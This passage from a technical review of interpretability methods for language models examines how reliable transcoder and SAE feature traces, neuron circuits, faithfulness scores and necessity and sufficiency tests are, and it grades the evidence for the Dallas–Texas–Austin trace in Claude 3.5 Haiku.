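A small change to the input shows the difference. Suppose the memorised feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, writes its value to the first three places, and is the only active feature near $p$. If we lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0.9, the original layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder outputs 0.9 in all three places, as if the second and third numbers depended on the first. A trace through this feature would show a single pattern being recognised, although the original layer does three separate calculations.

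This could happen with the MIT licence, which appears word for word in many files. A transcoder may have learned to recognise it as a whole even if the model partly works out the wording. A trace that seems to show memorisation therefore needs a check on slightly altered text, like the one the researchers ran with their made-up licence.

Olah suggests training transcoders to respond to small changes in the same way as the original layer. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes how each output number changes with each input number. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss removed the memorised feature in his example. Computing the full matrices would take too much computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors $v$ gives the same result on average, apart from a constant factor:

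$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{TC}}\,v\big\|^2$$

Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable in a language model. If one feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian includes small responses to those things, which the transcoder need not copy. Training could also produce features with steep slopes that are barely active, which would improve the match without improving the explanation. Olah presents the work as very preliminary, and it involves only an artificial example.

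### Checking against a mechanism researchers already knew

Researchers rarely know the correct mechanism in a real language model, but for the "greater-than" task they know part of it. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. Goodfire traced a greater-than prompt about a war that began in 1711 to see whether a cross-layer transcoder would lead to the same mechanism.

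Goodfire's results partly matched those of the earlier study. Several of the most influential features promoted large numbers, and the texts that activated them most strongly often had a larger number coming next. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" responded to later dates even in Roman numerals. Goodfire found these features without the many separate experiments that the earlier study required.

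However, the features depended on the starting year differently from the neurons. Goodfire ran about 100 prompts with different years and calculated which years each feature promoted. The top feature for "18" promoted years after 12, and especially years after 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributed only if the war began in 1711, and it promoted numbers around 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers and so worked against the task for many starting years.

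A collection of such features could still give the right answers if different ones were active for different years. The transcoder would then have replaced a general comparison with many special cases, like the lookup table for the XOR network. The experiment can't establish this, because Goodfire chose all the features from the 1711 prompt, which makes features specific to that year more likely to appear. The earlier study combined many prompts. The calculation also considers each feature alone and adds up everything it writes to later layers, so it misses how the features interact.

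### Training the dictionary again

If a trace describes the model and not the transcoder, a second transcoder for the same model should produce much the same trace. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random starting points disagree on most of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature with a similar encoder vector and a similar decoder vector, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

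| Features in dictionary | Shared features | Shared features that match a neuron | Share of activations from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

When the dictionary was about 30 times as large, the two transcoders shared little more than twice as many features. In the largest dictionary, about 86 percent of activations came from features that the second transcoder didn't reproduce. Retraining the transcoder would therefore change many of the nodes in a trace through this layer.

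The figures overstate how much the explanation would change, because two dictionaries can divide the same information among different features. In the experiment described earlier, Li rebuilt most of one SAE's attribution graph from another SAE's features, but only when inactive features were included. A supernode labelled "Texas" might therefore reappear with a different dictionary even if none of its features do. A claim about one particular feature, such as that it is the most important on a prompt, is much less secure.

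Many of the shared features closely match a single neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features. After training, the encoder vectors of neuron features were almost unrelated to their random starting directions. For other features in a TopK transcoder, the median cosine similarity with the starting direction was still 0.48, so some of what appears in a trace may be left over from the transcoder's random starting values. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features in use moved far from their starting directions, and a substantial number of shared features didn't match any neuron. The TopK results therefore may not apply to Anthropic's transcoders or to Gemma Scope.

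Neuron features also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the model on the effects of small input changes. In layer 22, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP layer had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Olah's point about superposition makes a value below 1 less worrying, but it doesn't explain why the features meant to separate mixed concepts contribute so little to the match.

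An intervention in Llama-3.1 8B supports the same conclusion. Ablating the contributions of neuron features that matched known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on additions from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Ablating less closely aligned features for the same task had no strong effect.

### Circuits from the model's own neurons

Tracing through neurons doesn't require a stand-in model. Neurons are part of the original model, so they don't depend on a random seed and leave no reconstruction error. The main objection has been that circuits built from neurons are far too large. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to match fewer than 100 features.

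*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison on the same subject–verb agreement tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. It used the activations inside an MLP layer instead of the coordinates of the layer's output, and this made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

SAE features still had a slight advantage over neurons when Arora and colleagues scored the units with integrated gradients. That advantage disappeared when they used relevance patching, the method with fixed coefficients described earlier. About 200 neurons were then enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so these results don't depend on a stand-in.

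The comparison was with SAEs, not cross-layer transcoders, and used a simple grammatical task. The scores used to choose the neurons still rely on linear approximations, so replacing transcoders with neurons doesn't make every edge exact. A small circuit may also still be hard to interpret, since neurons are harder to interpret at weaker activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons as replacements for the MLP layers in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons at each token and trained a linear map to adjust the result. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's final predictions closer to the original ones. Transcoders therefore seem to use part of their capacity on details of the activations that have little effect on the model's predictions. Transcoders still did better on the two-word phrases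 described earlier.

Some explanations hold up whichever units researchers use. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons in Llama that represent steps such as going from the city to the state, and steering them changed the answer. Transcoder features showed the same intermediate step in Haiku and Gemma-2 2B. This agreement makes it less likely that the Texas step is a product of one kind of dictionary, although the three models could have solved the problem in different ways. A stronger test would be to trace the same prediction in the same model with cross-layer transcoders, separate transcoders and neurons. The results won't always agree, as the MIT licence example shows.

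## What evidence makes a trace an explanation

A trace involves several claims, and readers easily take evidence for one as evidence for all of them. For example, "Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 'Austin' because it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas" implies that "Texas" features were active, that they raised the logit of "Austin", that the answer depended on them, and that "Dallas" influenced the answer through them. The last claim could be false even if the other three are true.

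### Seven claims, from weak to strong

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature was active | A positive activation, and a label that survives attempts to prove it wrong |
| It contributed to the prediction | An attribution score for a stated target |
| The prediction depended on it | Removing it changes the prediction as the trace forecast |
| It can produce the prediction | Inserting it into a contrasting prompt produces the token |
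| Its effect passed through a particular step | Holding that step at its original value shrinks the effect |
| The account holds beyond this prompt | Correct predictions for altered prompts, made in advance |
| The account is better than its rivals | Tests on which the rivals predict different results |

The order is only approximate, because a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. For example, inserting a feature can make the model produce a token even if that feature was inactive when the model produced the same token without the intervention.

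Even the first claim needs more evidence than a feature whose decoder vector points in the right direction. In a public SAE for GPT-2, Bal found a handful of decoder vectors that were each the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Labels based on the closest match would have been wrong for most of those concepts.

Researchers often don't test whether one group of features affects the output through a claimed intermediate step. Suppose removing the "Dallas" features lowers the logit difference by 4, but by only 1.5 when the researcher holds the "Texas" features at their original activations. Changes in the "Texas" features then account for 2.5 of the effect, and the other 1.5 reaches the output by other routes. If the routes interact, the split depends on which one the researcher holds fixed.

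For the last two claims, the strength of a result as evidence depends on how surprising it would be if the account were wrong. As an invented example, suppose "Austin" has a 95 percent chance of becoming less likely after an intervention under the two-step account, and a 60 percent chance under a rival account. If "Austin" does become less likely, the result favours the two-step account by a factor of only 1.6. If "Sacramento" has a 70 percent chance of appearing after a swap under the two-step account and a 1 percent chance under the rival, seeing "Sacramento" favours the two-step account by a factor of 70. One swap that produces the specific token predicted can therefore count for more than many interventions that only make a token less likely.

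### Necessity and sufficiency for one prediction

We define necessity and sufficiency for a given prompt, a baseline for removed features, and a target $m$, the logit difference between the predicted token and an alternative. A set of features is necessary if setting it to the baseline brings $m$ to zero or below, so that the predicted token's logit no longer exceeds the alternative's. The set is sufficient if $m$ stays above zero when we set everything outside it to the baseline. Whether a set meets either definition depends on the baseline and the alternative token, and a feature can have a large effect on $m$ without being necessary.

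A prediction is hard to explain when two parallel paths lead to it and either is enough alone. Suppose one path from "Dallas" to "Austin" goes through Texas and the other is a direct association. Both feed a later feature, which either path can bring to its maximum.

| Path through the state | Direct association | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 3 |
| removed | intact | 3 |
| intact | removed | 3 |
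| removed | removed | −1 |

Either path is sufficient on its own, so removing one at a time changes nothing, as with the redundant features described earlier. Removing both shows that at least one of them is needed. If the paths were irrelevant, the last row would also be 3.

We can turn this comparison into a number. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the drops in $m$ from removing each path and $D_{12}$ is the drop from removing both, the interaction is

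$$I=D_{12}-D_1-D_2$$

Here $I$ is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. $I$ is zero for paths that contribute independently. If the prediction needs both paths, removing either one has the full effect of 4, so $I$ is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. A positive value means the paths can replace each other, and a negative value means they depend on each other.

Joint ablation doesn't show what each path did on the original prompt. Both may have been at full strength, or the direct association may have been inactive until the researcher removed the other path. The earlier test for self-repair can distinguish these cases. If the researcher removes the path through the state and holds the direct association at its original value, a logit difference of 3 means the association was already strong enough on its own, and −1 means it was only a backup.

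The number of combinations limits this approach. Ten supernodes have 45 pairs and 1,023 non-empty subsets. A researcher can test all of these on a small model, but nobody could test every subset of 300 features. A second path may run through error nodes or inactive features, which the researcher wouldn't know to remove. If the prediction stays the same after the researcher removes every path in the trace, the trace is missing something.

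### Necessity and sufficiency in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) applied both ideas to GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Previous research had identified 26 attention heads involved in the task. Some are backups for others, which makes tests of single heads unreliable, so Makelov and colleagues intervened on whole groups of heads with the same role.

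They needed a standard for comparison, so they first built a dictionary from three facts that they knew mattered: the name that the model should predict (IO, for indirect object), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). The feature for each value is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \text{IO=Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

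Adding the three relevant features to the overall average gives a reconstruction $\hat a$ of the activation $a$. To test sufficiency, they replaced $a$ with $\hat a$ and divided the resulting logit difference by the original one, which averaged about 3.3. To test necessity, they removed the features and kept only the average and the reconstruction error:

$$a\;\leftarrow\;\mathbb{E}[a]+(a-\hat a)$$

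If the features contain everything relevant to the task, this should do as much damage as replacing the activation with the average alone. The necessity score measures how close it comes:

$$N=1-\frac{|m_{\text{error kept}}-m_{\text{average only}}|}{|m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{average only}}|}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 originally, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the error added back. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The missing 0.2 corresponds to useful information in the error that the features left out.

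The hand-built features did well on both tests, and so did SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on prompts for this task. SAEs trained on general web text did not, and Makelov and colleagues suspect that the general text was a poor fit for the task. Public dictionaries are also trained on general text, so traces that use them might also do poorly on such tests. But the SAEs in this comparison had a basic ReLU design, and newer designs might do better.

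These two scores measure all the features at a location together, so they can't show that a particular feature plays the role in its label. To test individual features, Makelov and colleagues tried to change one fact, such as the indirect object, by removing one SAE feature and adding another. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the activation from a prompt that contained the new name.

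An edit can pass this test even if the dictionary doesn't separate the two names and their order. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for each combination of names and order, and swapping that feature would replace all the information about the names. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The basic SAEs were clearly worse than the hand-built features when judged on both accuracy and size of edit. Two newer designs, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the hand-built features when trained on the task's own prompts. They did best when the researchers searched for the most effective features, and less well when the researchers chose features by how well a label fitted. On the "greater-than" task, swapping two features produced the correct prediction in 90 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent without the swap. On a third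 task, with SAEs trained on general text, changing as many as eight features had less effect than changing the hand-built features.

One attention head shows how a trace could still omit a cause. Its queries contain two names, the indirect object and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across many training settings, the SAEs found a reasonably matching feature for up to 85 percent of the indirect objects but at most 10 percent of the repeated names. The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated names. A trace through this head would probably include a feature for only one of two equally important causes and leave the other in an error node.

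### Faithfulness scores for circuits

The scale that Marks and colleagues used for their subject–verb circuits is the usual way to score a whole circuit. If $m(C)$ is the target with only circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ the target for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the target with everything removed, the score is

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Researchers call the result faithfulness, although it measures only the output and not the steps.

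A circuit can also score near 1 while omitting features that matter. In the earlier example, features A, B and C contributed 0.4, 1.8 and −1.2 to the logit difference, with a remainder of 0.5. A circuit containing only B scores (2.3 − 0.5)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 1.8, or 180 percent of the full effect, because it omits C, which works against the prediction. A circuit could score exactly 1 by omitting a supporting feature and an opposing one of the same size.

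The score also depends on what replaces the removed parts. Suppose "Texas" features and "capital" features each add 2 to the preference for "Austin" over an unrelated word, and the circuit contains only the "Texas" features.

| Removed features take their average over | Full model | Circuit only | Everything removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary text | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| questions about state capitals | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

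The second average still contains the information that the question asks for a capital, so the circuit only has to supply the state. With the first average, the circuit would have to supply both. Either choice is acceptable, but they test different claims. Makelov and colleagues chose an average over prompts for their task because it keeps shared information, such as grammar, and erases only what differs between the prompts.

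Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that existing faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. A claim that a circuit "explains 90 percent of the behaviour" is therefore incomplete without the replacement values used in the ablation, and two circuits are comparable only if researchers tested them the same way.

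### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit, and they found 85 that compute XOR perfectly when isolated from the rest of the network.

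They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. XOR has several equivalent formulas with different intermediate steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". On average, each of the 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each intermediate step. A match had to pass interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

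These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm but locate it in different neurons. If a network computes a value in one layer and passes it on to the next, both locations may be correct. A circuit that works in isolation also needn't be what the full network relied on for a given input. But this objection doesn't explain why two different algorithms passed the intervention test in the same network.

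Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't leave a single explanation either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

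Language models are far larger than toy networks and learn far more tasks. These two differences have opposite effects, and we can't tell from toy networks which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

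An attribution graph has an advantage over these searches, which can accept any circuit that gives the right output. Its edges are computed from the trained weights and the activations on one prompt, so a given dictionary produces only one graph for that prompt. A different dictionary can produce a different graph, as in the MIT licence example.

### Mappings that can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, make a more general argument. To show that a network implements an algorithm, researchers often train a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They test the map with interchange interventions and report the share of correct outputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

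- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activation can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

This is roughly because activations that differ for every input contain the whole input. A complex enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the intervention, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

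The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on identifying indirect objects, using an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a powerful enough nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. The largest model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect fit at every stage of training.

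One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored higher as the model's own performance improved, and came close to perfect only after full training. A method that detects what a model has learned should behave this way. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that models represent the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not represented this way. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

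A second reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can use limited data to learn one that works on unseen inputs.

Feature traces leave less room for this kind of overfitting because features are linear directions, and researchers train the dictionary to reconstruct activations without specifying which algorithm they hope to find. But researchers still choose how to group features, how strongly to steer them and which layers to patch. Settling these choices on one set of prompts and reporting results on another serves the same purpose as testing on new names.

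### Readable features in untrained networks

Feature labels also need a control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE, then used the label to judge whether the words highlighted in new text were the ones that activated the feature.

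In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, labels for features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, and the scores dropped almost to chance. The test can therefore show whether features follow the text, but it often can't show whether the model learned anything.

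A possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already present in language. Suppose a token's vector is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are not zero. Multiplying by any random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z$$

This is still a sum of a few directions with the same activations, and an SAE can find those directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser, but they do not determine which explanation matters more.

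The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.4. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models, entropy generally stayed lower, and most features responded to only one or a few tokens.

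Heap and colleagues claim that high average label scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. This limits the first of the seven claims more than the others. A feature that reliably responds to "Dallas" could exist in an untrained network, so a good label for it is no evidence of learned computation. But nobody would expect an untrained network to answer "Sacramento" after its state features were swapped.

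Randomizing a model's weights tests whether a result depends on what the model learned, while using a random dictionary for a trained model tests whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Makelov and colleagues ran the second kind of control by freezing an SAE's decoder vectors at their random starting values, and edits using those vectors worked much less well. For attribution graphs, a useful control would be to run the whole procedure, including automatic labelling and grouping, on a model with random weights. If the resulting graphs looked as complete and readable as those for the trained model, neither quality would count as evidence.

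### Useful explanations and true ones

If several explanations pass every test, some researchers accept any of them that lets them predict and control the model. Others insist that an explanation must name the steps the model actually took, and that the existing tests are too weak.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this difference mattered. One group, including Makelov, argued that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the model's mechanism. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control. Both can be right, because they use different standards for an explanation. The concern about dormant pathways also applies to steering a feature at several times its normal activation.

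An advantage of the practical standard is that researchers can check it by counting correct predictions and seeing whether a repair works. They have no independent record of a large model's true mechanism to compare with a trace. Two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions, and Méloux and colleagues mention them as a case where incompatible accounts coexist. If two explanations of a language model agreed on every possible prompt and intervention, choosing between them would make no practical difference.

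But researchers test only a small number of cases, and a repair can work even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Ablating the "urgent medication reminders" group stopped Llama's harmful advice, but anyone who relied on that label would have expected the ablation to change little else, and might have damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. A lookup table and a general rule can also give the same answer for every tested year and different answers for the next one. The more a user needs to predict a model's behavior in untested situations, the more it matters whether the explanation describes the steps the model actually takes.

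A trace is also a historical claim about how the model produced one particular token. An account can help to control the model without establishing that claim. The stricter standard therefore seems right for traces, although prediction and intervention are still the only ways to gather evidence that a trace meets it.

### Grading the Dallas trace

The grades below are for Lindsey and colleagues' account of how Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

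| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| "Texas" features were active | Well supported |
| They contributed to "Austin" | Supported, but the amount is uncertain |
| The answer depended on them | Partly supported |
| Features for a state can determine the capital | Well supported |
| The effect of "Dallas" passed through "Texas" | Partly supported |
| The account holds for other prompts | Limited support |
| The account is better than its rivals | Better than pure association, but not than a mixture |

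The activations are measurements, and the swap supports the label "Texas", at least for the group as a whole. The graph contains positive edges from "Texas" towards "Austin", but their sizes are exact only for the local replacement model.

It is less certain whether Haiku's answer depended on the "Texas" features. The experiments pushed features to negative values or inserted a rival state, so they don't show what Haiku would have answered with the "Texas" features at zero. In Llama, zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group made "Austin" less likely but left it the top answer, so the group mattered but wasn't necessary by the strict definition. Haiku could behave the same way, because its graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

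The "Sacramento" result is the best evidence in the case. It supports the claim that features for a state can determine which capital Haiku names. It also counts heavily against the rival account, in which Haiku only associates two Texan cities, because that account gives no reason to expect the capital of California.

The evidence from other Haiku prompts is more limited and comes mainly from the matching graph for Oakland. A stronger test would use many cities, chosen in advance, including some that rarely appear in text alongside their state capital. The direct association should be weak for those cities, so if the account is right, Haiku should rely more on the state.

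The remaining alternative is that both paths contribute, as the graph suggests. Four runs would measure how much each path matters: one with both paths intact, one with the "Texas" features set to zero, one with the "Dallas" features set to zero and "Texas" held at its original value, and one with both groups set to zero. If "Austin" lost its lead only in the last run, Haiku would be using two parallel paths, and "because it had worked out that Dallas is in Texas" would be only half of the explanation.
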